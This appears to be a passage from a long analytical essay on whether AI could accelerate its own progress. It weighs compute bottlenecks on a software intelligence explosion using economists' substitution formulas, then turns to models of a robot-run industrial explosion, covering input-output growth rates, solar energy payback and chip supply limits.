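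If that is right, some apparent software progress came from adding chips and would stop if the supply of chips did. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly found that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most computation to find and test. But the transformer experiments went up to only 10¹⁸ operations, 100,000 times fewer than the scale in the conclusion. Ho also points out that models had recently improved without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data.

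### Three loops with different delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. AI could improve AI software, improve the design and manufacture of chips, or work with robots to build more fabs and make more chips.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone would accelerate | Room for improvement |
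|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | About 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Months to bring a new process into fabs, many months to print the chips | About 65% | About 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years to build new fabs | About 80% | About 10⁵ times on Earth |

Forethought calls these figures very rough. They assume that AI already does all the work in the loop, and they leave out regulation and war. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and at about 90% for all three loops. So the software loop, which has the shortest delay, is also the least likely to accelerate on its own. People who doubt a software explosion can therefore still expect a slower one that would have to wait for fabs to make new chips.

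The software figure comes from a comparison with people. Forethought estimates that a human brain learns with about 10²⁴ operations. If the first AI to match the best people takes 10²⁹ operations to train, software could become 100,000 times more efficient before it needed as few operations as a person to learn. Forethought guesses that a further improvement of about 10⁷ times might be possible, with very wide uncertainty.

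Forethought thinks software progress could in theory become 100 times as fast as it has been, doubling the effective computing power for training roughly every day. At that speed, a 10¹²-fold gain would take about 40 days. But training a new model now takes about three months, so AI would first have to shorten the training or find improvements that don't need a new model.

The software loop accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, because each doubling of efficiency then arrives sooner than the last. If efficiency less than doubles, progress slows. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimated 0.83 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of effort in the chess program Stockfish, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could exceed 1. The central estimates for four other kinds of software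 were above 1, but each relied on a single growth rate. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 for AI, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

These figures come from years when researchers had more and more computing power. For Stockfish, Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran, and every test uses computer time. We can't infer from these figures what would happen if research labour grew a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same. Epoch AI warned that software progress may depend on better hardware, which could prevent an explosion from software alone.

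### What is essential and hard to improve

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) builds on an observation by William Baumol to explain what happens when one input becomes abundant and another doesn't. Industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while the share of slower ones, including many services, grows. Economic growth then depends less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

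Their example is that the fastest computers of 2016 were about 10¹¹ times as fast as those of the Second World War, but power plants had become only modestly more efficient, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much further they can improve. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, adds that desktop computers now have 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times more productive.

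Aghion and his co-authors do not rule out an explosion. In one of their models, output becomes infinite in a finite time if AI does all research and ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. They give three reasons why this might not happen. AI might be unable to do some essential task. Good ideas might run out however good AI is at finding them, since a better fisherman "wouldn't change what is in the pond". Some essential input might improve only slowly, even if a superintelligence did all the work.

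In AI research, that input would be computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and the final training of its models took the rest.

### A cap on the speed of research

The usual formula for combining two such inputs is:

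Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

- Y is the speed of software progress, with today's speed as 1.
- K is the computing power available for experiments, with today's amount as 1.
- L is the research labour of people and AI together, with today's amount as 1.
- a is the weight of computing power, between 0 and 1. Labour has the remaining weight, 1 − a.
- r describes how easily one input can replace the other. At r = 1 they are interchangeable, and below zero each is essential.

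Economists call this a constant-elasticity formula because it assumes that the inputs are equally easy to exchange whatever the amounts.

Suppose the number of chips stays fixed, so that K = 1, while AI supplies unlimited labour. If r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero as L grows, which leaves only the term for computing power:

highest possible Y = a^(1/r)

With a = 0.5 and r = −0.2, this is 0.5^(−5) = 2⁵ = 32. Software could not improve more than 32 times as fast as it does today, no matter how many AI researchers there were or how clever they were. The table gives the speed for other values of r, still with a = 0.5.

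| Research labour | r = −0.4 | r = −0.2 | r = −0.1 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 109 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | No cap |

The value of r makes little difference with ten times the labour, but with a million times the labour it determines whether research goes six times faster or a thousand times faster. The early effects of AI on research will therefore be of little use for estimating the cap.

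Raising the weight on computing power from one half to two thirds lowers the cap at r = −0.2 from 32 to about 7.6. The cap is also proportional to K, so doubling the chips available for experiments would double it. Once AI labour was abundant, the speed of software research would therefore depend on how quickly fabs could deliver chips.

Even a low cap would allow rapid progress for a while. At 5.7 times today's speed, ten years of progress would take 21 months. But if ideas become harder to find, each new one takes more experiments than the last. A fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of experiments at a time, so progress would slow.

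### Davidson's case for a higher cap

The sceptics' value for r comes from other industries. Epoch AI, in a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), cited a study of American manufacturing that implies r is about −0.4. Epoch AI argued that a value like this would end a software explosion before efficiency had risen tenfold. It accepted that nobody had a good estimate for AI research, but thought the rest of the economy should guide expectations.

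Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay, thinks the rest of the economy is a poor guide. Estimates of r from other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the cap between about 2 and 100. But in such studies, labour per machine often varies only about twofold, whereas an explosion would multiply research labour by many thousands. The studies also count workers without considering how clever they are. In a survey Davidson mentions, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI would progress six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company, instead of the median one.

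Davidson also notes that r tends to be closer to zero in studies that cover longer periods. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce can't do much with the extra workers at first, but over the years its managers can reorganise production to use them well. He argues that fast-thinking AI might reorganise its own research in days or weeks.

His most interesting argument is that researchers need experiments rather than computing power itself. If a better training method halves the computation an experiment takes, the same chips can run twice as many, so the supply of experiments would grow as software improves. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that these grow as the models do. Davidson replies that the number of experiments of that size the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew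 faster than the total supply of chips. If such experiments had been essential, he argues, software progress should have slowed.

This is good evidence against one kind of bottleneck but weaker evidence against the others, because the total computing power for smaller experiments grew enormously over the same ten years. Nobody has seen software progress continue for long without that growth.

Davidson also finds the low caps hard to believe. He thinks a developer with unlimited clever labour could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failures early and improve every part of the system, which together should bring more than a tenfold speed-up. But he is estimating r from a guess about the cap, when the purpose of estimating r was to find the cap. He acknowledges that a sceptic could just accept that the cap is low.

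He adds that a chip shortage could prevent superintelligence only if it blocked every route there, including those that avoid large experiments. Such a route might rely on better data, better tools built around existing models, or learning how to predict the results of large runs from tiny ones.

He concludes that r is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so computing power would hold back an explosion only at a late stage. He thinks the exact value within that range matters little until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. In the table, it seems to matter earlier, since at 1,000 times today's labour the speed is already 10 at one end of his range and 32 at the other.

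Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion despite these limits at 10% to 40%. He defines it as effective training computation growing at least 100,000-fold within a year, without new hardware. So even he thinks it probably won't happen, but a 10% chance of something so large would be reason enough to prepare for it.

### Evidence from four AI developers

The prices AI companies pay offer a more direct way to estimate r. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. A company that can easily use chips in place of people should respond by buying much more computing power per researcher, while a company that needs both in fixed proportions should keep that ratio the same.

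Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this reasoning to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage rise in computing power per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. It converts to the r of the formula:

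r = (elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity

An elasticity above 1 makes r positive, so there is no cap. Whitfill and Wu made one estimate in which research depends on raw computing power and another in which it depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models.

| What research is assumed to need | Elasticity | r | Cap on speed, with a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.58 | 0.61 | None |
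| Computing power, with its price calculated differently | 0.893 | −0.12 | About 300 |
| Experiments close in size to the largest models | −0.10, in effect 0 | Negative without limit | 1, or no speed-up at all |

The two main results differ because chips became cheaper while models became much larger. Computing power fell in price relative to wages, but the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies bought more computing power per worker, either because it was cheaper (judging by the first price) or because they couldn't do without it even though experiments had become more expensive (judging by the second).

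One of Whitfill and Wu's extra checks gives an estimate of 0.893, which is below 1, while their main result is above 1. The lower estimate brings back a cap, though a high one, so it is generous to call the results of the checks "qualitatively similar", as they do.

They acknowledge that the data are poor. They had no figures for each company's research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. A different fraction would not change the estimates if it stayed constant over the years. If it varied, both estimates could be wrong, and the one for near-frontier experiments could be "badly wrong". Epoch AI's figure of 90% for experiments at OpenAI is very different, though the two sources may define research differently.

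The data are therefore consistent with anything from no cap to no speed-up. The answer depends on whether researchers can learn from ever smaller experiments. Predicting a large run from one a thousandth of its size helps, but if that fraction stays fixed, the experiments must still grow with the models. AI would have to keep improving at such predictions to escape the limit.

Whitfill and Ho's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes gathering better evidence by giving research teams randomly chosen budgets of computing power. An automatically generated summary of that essay adds that removing the cap does not guarantee an explosion. If computing power accounts for about two thirds of research input and stays fixed, extra labour brings only a third of the usual return even at r = 0, which would put the software loop below the level at which it accelerates.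 The question was still open in October 2026, when *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* modelled how AI might replace human researchers but left the limits on computing power to future work.

### Is AI already speeding up its own progress?

Cunningham and his co-authors approached the problem by measuring the loop as it runs today. They looked for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in chips or human labour. In their model this happens when three quantities multiply to more than 1:

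- the growth in software efficiency for each unit of growth in research effort
- the gain in research effort from a more capable AI
- the gain in capability from more efficient software

They set the first factor to 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. They set the third to 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. The product then exceeds 1 only if the second factor is more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

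To compare this with experience, Cunningham and colleagues took two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. By 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9% per point

That is below the threshold. At 15% per point, 16 points would have made the staff about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues also think the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

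The conclusion depends heavily on the rate of software progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold, as Ho guesses, the first quantity rises from 1 to about 2.1. The threshold then drops to about 7% per point, and the same 9% would exceed it. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may well be growing faster than threefold a year.

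An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview made better choices in AI research than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. If the latest points are worth more than the earlier ones, the loop could be closer to the threshold than the average suggests.

Even if an acceleration begins, it could stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of training than others. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power in a training run, and AI eliminates the computing power needed for one of them. The run then needs half as much computing power, so efficiency has doubled, but it can't rise further until somebody improves the other process. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to chips instead of laboratory time. Cunningham and colleagues also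 think AI may accelerate first at tasks a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and more slowly at the rest, which is close to Reed's prediction.

Revenue creates a slower feedback loop, in which better AI earns more money to buy more chips, which are used to build still better AI. For the industry as a whole, this loop can run only as fast as the supply of chips grows.

### What better software leaves unbuilt

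More efficient software can ease the limits on how much AI people can run, and perhaps on how fast it improves. If software cut the computation each mind needs by a factor of ten, one gigawatt would support 25 million minds instead of 2.5 million, with no additional servers. A developer waiting in the Texas grid queue could get more work out of its existing sites. Most of the estimates above concern training, though, and the gains in running a trained model may be different.

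Better software does much less to ease the limits on what AI can achieve in the world. Aghion and colleagues divided work into cognitive and physical tasks, and thought it uncontroversial that production needs both. The formula for research then applies to the whole economy, with physical work in place of computing power. If each kind of work had half the weight and r were −0.4, unlimited intelligence would bring an enormous but limited gain, multiplying output by at most 5.7 unless physical work also became more productive or more plentiful.

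Davidson's best replies are weaker here. AI may be able to reorganise its own research within weeks, but replacing a power grid's transformers and lines takes years. Better training methods let the same chips run more AI experiments, but they don't add incubators to a biology lab.

Aghion and colleagues also describe a way out, in which a superintelligence uses what it knows to make physical work itself more productive.

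## 2025 to 2026: could AI-run industry rebuild its own supply chain?

If a superintelligence made physical work productive enough, machines might one day build and run more machines without human labour. This could lead to runaway growth, which forecasters call an industrial explosion. Such an economy could build its own mines, fabs and power plants, so a shortage would last only until the machines had expanded production.

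Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how AI-run industry might rebuild its own supply chain in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note. They expect this to begin after AI has taken over office work and to go more slowly than progress in software, because factories take longer to build than models take to train.

| Stage | Estimated speed | Basis of the estimate |
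|---|---|---|
| People work under AI direction | One-time rise in output of about 10 times | Differences in productivity between workers and between firms |
| Robots run the factories | Doubling about once a year at first | What factories and robots produce compared with what they cost |
| Nanotechnology | Doubling in days or weeks | How fast small animals breed |

### From AI-directed workers to nanotechnology

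In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI tells them how. A worker might wear a phone whose camera lets an AI watch each task and suggest improvements. Davidson and Hadshar think this could make workers about twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better planning might triple the output of a typical firm, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average one. Office workers who moved to manual jobs could double output again. Together these gains would multiply output by 12, or roughly 10.

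The gains probably overlap, because good firms tend to hire good workers. A factory that makes ten times as much also uses about ten times the materials. Directing people better would add little in a leading-edge fab, which is already highly automated.

Davidson and Hadshar estimated the speed of robot factories in two ways. American manufacturing produced value in 2022 equal to about half of its physical capital, meaning its buildings and equipment. If all that output had been new factories and machines, the capital would have doubled in about two years. They expected better management by AI to shorten this to a year or less. Their other estimate starts from the pay of a manual labourer. A robot that worked day and night at twice the usual pace would do six times as much:

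$40,000 × 6 = $240,000 of work a year

$100,000 per robot ÷ $240,000 ≈ 0.4 years, or 5 months

They then raised the figure from five months to one or two years, because making so many robots would require new factories. They lowered it again to about a year to account for cheap AI labour in robot design and management. Both estimates include adjustments by factors of two or more, so their agreement on one year is weaker evidence than it looks. Most recently, the number of robots in the world took six years to double.

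Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If that took three doublings, the first three would take a year each, the next three half a year each, and so on:

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years

Mathematically, any number of doublings would fit into six years, so something physical must eventually stop the acceleration. Davidson and Hadshar used biology to estimate the maximum speed. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. They think very small machines, such as Drexler's molecular factories, might double as quickly. Fruit flies show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but not that industry could, because industry also has to make things like steel beams and computer chips.

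Davidson and Hadshar guess that scarce resources won't prevent any of this. In the version of *The Industrial Explosion* they posted for discussion, they write that efficiency, substitutes and better mining have always kept resource shortages from capping economic growth. A reader replied that for most of history people lived at the Malthusian limit, where population grew until food ran short, and that population would have grown much faster with endless good land. The modern record is also a poor guide because it comes from economies that took many years to double in size.

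### The fastest an economy can copy itself

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder replaced these comparisons with a much more detailed calculation of how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work using today's production methods. Binder trained as a physicist and works on biosecurity at the funder Coefficient Giving.

Binder started from the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from every other. The column for cars, for example, gives the dollars of steel, electricity and plastic that go into each dollar of cars. He added data on how much equipment each industry needs for a dollar of yearly output and how quickly that equipment wears out.

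If nobody consumes anything and all output goes back into production, every industry must satisfy this equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

- x lists the yearly output of each industry.
- Ax is the output that industries use up while making other things.
- Dx is the output that replaces worn equipment.
- B gives the equipment each industry needs per dollar of output, so gBx is the new equipment for growth at rate g.

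A computer finds the mix of industries that allows the highest g, which economists call the von Neumann growth rate. Robots can't push growth above this rate without better production methods, because every machine they make already goes into making more machines.

Imagine an economy with a single industry, whose machines make copies of themselves. Each machine produces 0.9 of a new machine a year, and a tenth of all machines wear out:

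g = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 a year

doubling time = 0.69 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.87 years, or about 10 months

Now suppose each new machine takes three months to install. The machines that start work today left the factory three months ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−0.25g). Growth must then satisfy:

g = 0.9 × e^(−0.25g) − 0.1

g ≈ 0.66 a year, for a doubling time of about 12.6 months

The table extends the example to longer delays, and to machines that produce twice as much.

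| Delay | Doubling time, 0.9 machines a year | Doubling time, 1.8 machines a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 months | 4.9 months |
| 3 months | 12.6 months | 6.8 months |
| 1 year | 18 months | 11 months |
| 2 years | 24 months | 16 months |

Doubling the productivity of the machines cuts the doubling time by more than half if there is no delay, but by only a third if there is a two-year delay. Delays therefore matter more as the technology improves. They also matter more here than in an industry that grows on outside money, where a long wait only postpones the growth. An economy that has to build itself can't use machines that are still waiting to be installed, so it grows more slowly for as long as the delays last.

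### What robots, mines and building sites cost

Binder began by assuming that labour was free, then subtracted one cost at a time. The figures below assume that factories run around the clock, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance.

| Costs included | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and materials only | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing added | 0.79 | 11 months |
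| More expensive mining and fuel added | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction delays added | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Ordinary consumption added | 0.32 | 26 months |

Robots and computing have little effect on growth because Binder expects them to be cheap. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people, while one server with eight processors replaces about 130 workers. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing each worker took ten times the computing power, growth before delays would fall from 0.788 to 0.46 a year, and doubling would take 18 months.

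The result isn't specific to the United States. Using coarser tables and assuming free labour, Binder found growth rates from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding two countries with unreliable figures.

Binder's findings on the common metals are reassuring. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would mean mining roughly another 800 million tonnes. Miners would have to work poorer ores, and Binder estimates that each tonne of copper would then need about 1.4 times as much mining equipment as today. In an economy ten times today's size, it would need 3.3 times as much, and the ore would be almost as poor as ordinary rock, in which copper atoms are scattered. Extracting copper from such rock might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and iron, the metal a growing industry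 needs most, is plentiful. Binder concluded that mineral depletion would lower growth by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings.

Some of the minor metals are scarcer. In an economy ten times the size of today's, mining a tonne of dysprosium, which helps magnets withstand heat, would take about seven times as much equipment, because miners would have to dig up so much of the other rare earths to get it. Binder's review of individual metals doesn't include gallium or germanium. They are too small a part of the economy to change the growth rate he estimates, even if a fab can't run without them.

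Oil is a bigger problem because people have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. There is plenty of coal, but burning so much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder therefore calculated growth for economies that run entirely on electricity. At the prices he expects in 2030, growth before delays would be 0.50 a year with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of batteries.

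The headline rate of 0.59 doesn't use these slower figures. Binder allowed for both poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels by doubling the equipment that mining needs, which is a much smaller burden on the economy than a new electricity system. If construction delays slowed the solar economy in the same proportion, it would double about every 22 months instead of every 14. A reader also pointed out, and Binder accepted, that four hours of batteries wouldn't last the night.

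Binder assumed that materials sit idle for an average of six months in buildings and one month in equipment. This is ambitious but has some precedent, since Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Raising the delay for buildings alone to two years would cut the 0.79 to 0.49. In a later calculation, he left out delays from equipment queues and permits. He estimated that a power transformer takes three months to make, but American buyers in 2026 wait more than two years for one. A robot economy could shorten that queue by building more transformer factories, but it would first have to build them, and it might still need permits.

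### Starting from today's economy

An economy can't reach these growth rates immediately, because it makes too little of what fast growth requires. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of American output to 17.1% in Binder's fastest-growing mix, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Binder expects the shift to take several years.

He modelled it industry by industry, keeping people's consumption at or above today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts so small, but energy takes much longer. Energy production would need 2.4 years to double even if factories ran around the clock, construction were instant and all output beyond today's consumption went into growth. If half of all output went into growth and construction took half a year, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second only 2.3 more.

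The count starts once AI and robots can do every job, so it excludes any years spent developing the robots. At face value, Binder's results support the sceptics over the first two or three years but their opponents over the first ten.

Industry could also grow faster than this once engineers redesigned it for robots. A factory without people needs no offices, and its vehicles need no drivers' cabs. As Binder explains in Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, cheap, disposable infrastructure would also suit a fast-growing economy. If the economy doubles every year, it will be about a thousand times larger in ten years, so a machine that still works then will hardly matter. Some old methods might also return. American industry in 1947 used more workers but less machinery, which would make sense in an economy where labour costs almost nothing.

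With such changes, Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Some inputs are very uncertain. Claude estimated how far engineers could cut the cost of each kind of equipment, and no measurements support those estimates.

Binder also expects smaller gains from better management than Davidson and Hadshar do. By his figures, a plant in the top tenth of a typical industry gets at least 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and AI could remove about a third of such differences. That would raise a typical firm's output by much less than a factor of three.

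### A solar grid that repays its energy in days

Energy is the hardest industry in Binder's tables to expand quickly. He therefore calculated how fast it could grow with technology that nobody has yet built at scale. He used the energy payback time, which is how long a power system must run to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that ran only on such panels could grow by at most a tenth a day, so it would take at least about seven days to double, even if nothing else needed energy.

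Solar power is far from this today. If American industry switched to electricity from large solar farms, the payback time would be about 1.6 years, counting everything that goes into making the panels. Much of the panels' mass only helps them survive 25 years outdoors, but in an economy that doubled every few months, they would need to last only a year.

In Binder's minimal design, robots would unroll a thin solar film on the ground, like the plastic sheeting farmers spread over fields, and fix it with steel staples. The film would contain two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light well, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre would weigh about 100 grams and deliver an average of 40 watts. At night, power would come from batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. Aluminium lines would carry the power.

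With storage and 1,000 kilometres of lines, each watt of steady supply would take about 900,000 joules to build. One watt is one joule a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

900,000 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 10 days

Binder then added the energy needed to build the factories and the time that materials spend in them. The shortest possible doubling time was then 16 days. His other versions, with and without storage or long lines, gave about 9 to 23 days when the factories were close together. Even with 12 days of transport between steps, the doubling times stayed between ten days and about a month.

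Several parts of the design have never worked under the conditions it requires. Nobody makes double-layer perovskite panels on a large scale, and the film would have to survive a year of weather. In laboratories, the catalyst for the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours. Binder says a simpler catalyst would make the batteries only slightly less efficient, so the film is the larger risk. He developed the design with Claude's help, and Claude also sized the lightest plant for each production step.

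The design also needs unusual elements. Supplying 100 terawatts, a few doublings above the world's present power use, would take about 9.1 million tonnes of iodine and 0.31 million tonnes of caesium. Known reserves, the deposits worth mining now, are 6.3 million tonnes of iodine and at most 0.19 million tonnes of caesium. If the power supply started at 18 terawatts and doubled every 16 days, it would pass 100 terawatts in about 40 days, so miners would have to extract the world's entire reserves of both elements even sooner. Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater, at a higher cost, and thinks panels without caesium should be possible. Tin would run short next, as the power supply approached 1,000 terawatts.

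This calculation puts an upper limit on how fast energy production could grow, but doesn't show that the rest of the economy could grow as fast. Binder thinks mining and smelting probably could. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and silicon chips, because their supply chains are much longer and harder to analyse from first principles.

### The dispute over chips

A reader of the first part had already said they had long suspected that doubling the output of leading-edge chips would be the main bottleneck to doubling the economy's physical capital, and that doing it every year with current technology might be difficult. On balance, the reader still thought a fairly fast industrial explosion was likely to be possible, but wanted someone to analyse chips separately.

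Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that his calculation concerns an economy that has already rearranged itself for growth. He argued that chips would be a small part of that economy's capital even on pessimistic assumptions, and that it could make up for long waits by starting more production. He admitted that he hadn't looked at chips in detail and that a bottleneck might be "hidden within a larger sector", which he thought would be easy to check. He also assumed that an artificial mind needs about as much computation as a human brain. He conceded that chips could slow growth considerably if it needed a thousand times more, though he expected the cost to fall before long.

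The reader was not persuaded. They disagreed about whether extra spending could make up for long waits, since the industry is very complex and would have to expand enormously. Perhaps chips would hold back the fourth doubling instead of the first.

The number of chips needed depends heavily on how much computation each mind needs. In Binder's model of the transition, the economy has about 20 million robots after four years. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would need roughly 10 million H100-equivalents, fewer than were running at the end of 2025. At 10¹⁷, the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, they would need roughly a billion, or 50 times as many as chip companies had sold by then. These estimates cover only the robots, and the AI that replaced office workers would need more.

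A $425,000 server that replaces 130 workers costs about $3,300 per worker. If minds needed a thousand times more computation, replacing each worker would take $3.3 million of servers, for a job that now pays about $70,000 a year. Few employers would pay that, and most of the labour in Binder's economy would no longer be nearly free.

The timing of a shortage also depends on how fast chip supply grows. Suppose the economy grows at Binder's rate of 0.59 a year and its need for computing power grows in proportion. The last column of the table assumes that the economy starts with ten times the computing power it needs.

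| Growth in computing power | Fastest lasting growth once chips run short | When a tenfold surplus runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 14% a year (fabs grow as now, designs stay the same) | Doubling every 5.3 years | After 5 years, or about 4 doublings |
| 54% a year (designs also improve as now) | Doubling every 19 months | After 15 years, or about 12 doublings |

The first row fits Binder's assumption that technology stands still, and the shortage is roughly where the reader suspected. In the second row, chips slow the industrial explosion but don't end it. Both rows leave out any speedup in fab construction from robots. They also understate how fast the stock of chips would grow at first, because so many of the chips in use are new.

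In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, the Samsung engineer's best case for robots and AI is growth of about 18% a year, which would mean doubling only every four years. But that forecast covers only two or three years, which is shorter than Binder's own transition. The engineer and Binder directly disagree only about whether fabs could keep up after that.

### What an average industry can hide

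Binder's tables count money, so they treat a dollar's worth of one chip machine the same as a dollar's worth of another. Suppose 99% of an industry's equipment by value comes from suppliers that can double their output every year, and the last 1% comes from one supplier that can add only 30% a year. On average, the industry would appear to nearly double its output each year. But if every finished machine needs the slow supplier's part, output after three years would be only 2.2 times as high, not 8 times.

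If leading-edge capacity had to double every year with today's chip designs, fabs would need roughly 275 extra EUV machines in the first year and 550 in the second, but ASML plans to make only about 85 in 2027. An input-output table can't show this shortfall. Binder's calculation also treats the United States as a closed economy, so it assumes American factories could make whatever the country now imports, including EUV machines from the Netherlands and processors from Taiwan.

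Dividing the industry more finely would help. If EUV machines had their own column, Binder could limit how fast their output grows and see whether that slowed the whole economy. Know-how is harder to add. If TSMC and a new company bought identical equipment, the table would give them the same output, although only TSMC knows how to make nearly every chip work. In later calculations Binder gave fabs extra time to start up, but this assumes their owners already know how to run them.

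A superintelligence might supply the missing know-how, but a table of purchases contains no information about how many rounds of testing it would need.

The tables can also overstate a bottleneck because they assume that each product always needs the same amount of each input. When an input runs short, people use less of it. Another reader suggested that it might be hard to make many more EUV machines but much easier to make more of the older kinds of chip. Most factory machinery can run on older chips, so a shortage of the newest ones would delay only the AI itself.

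### Why anyone would build so much

Some readers asked who would want all this output. One wrote that growth should depend on how quickly people want more things, and that nobody buys a car every other day. Others replied that governments might use the factories for an arms race, or to remake the world to suit an ideology.

Binder gives an example of why restraint might fail. Two countries start at the same size, and each could grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will have about twice the output of the second after two years. This is a good reason to expect pressure to grow, but governments also compete for the support of voters, who may object to factories everywhere. The person who shared Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had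 said very little about how likely it was.

Economists had debated this possibility more generally before Binder built his model. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* summarises a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who asked whether AI could make the economy grow at least ten times as fast as it does now. A larger economy produces more new ideas, which make everything more productive. If AI could replace workers, labour would grow along with the economy, and growth would keep speeding up. They called this argument strong evidence but "not unfaltering", because growth may depend on bottlenecks that such models leave out. They thought explosive growth was plausible and listed physical bottlenecks in production among the open questions.

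By Binder's figures, ordinary factories, common metals and building sites would not prevent a doubling every year or two. That narrows the question to the most specialised products, for which he has no comparable calculation. In July 2026 Epoch AI proposed making estimates for specific technologies under stated assumptions about AI. For EUV machines, a forecaster might state how capable the AI is and how many robots it controls, then estimate how long it would take to train more mirror-makers or build a rival to ASML.
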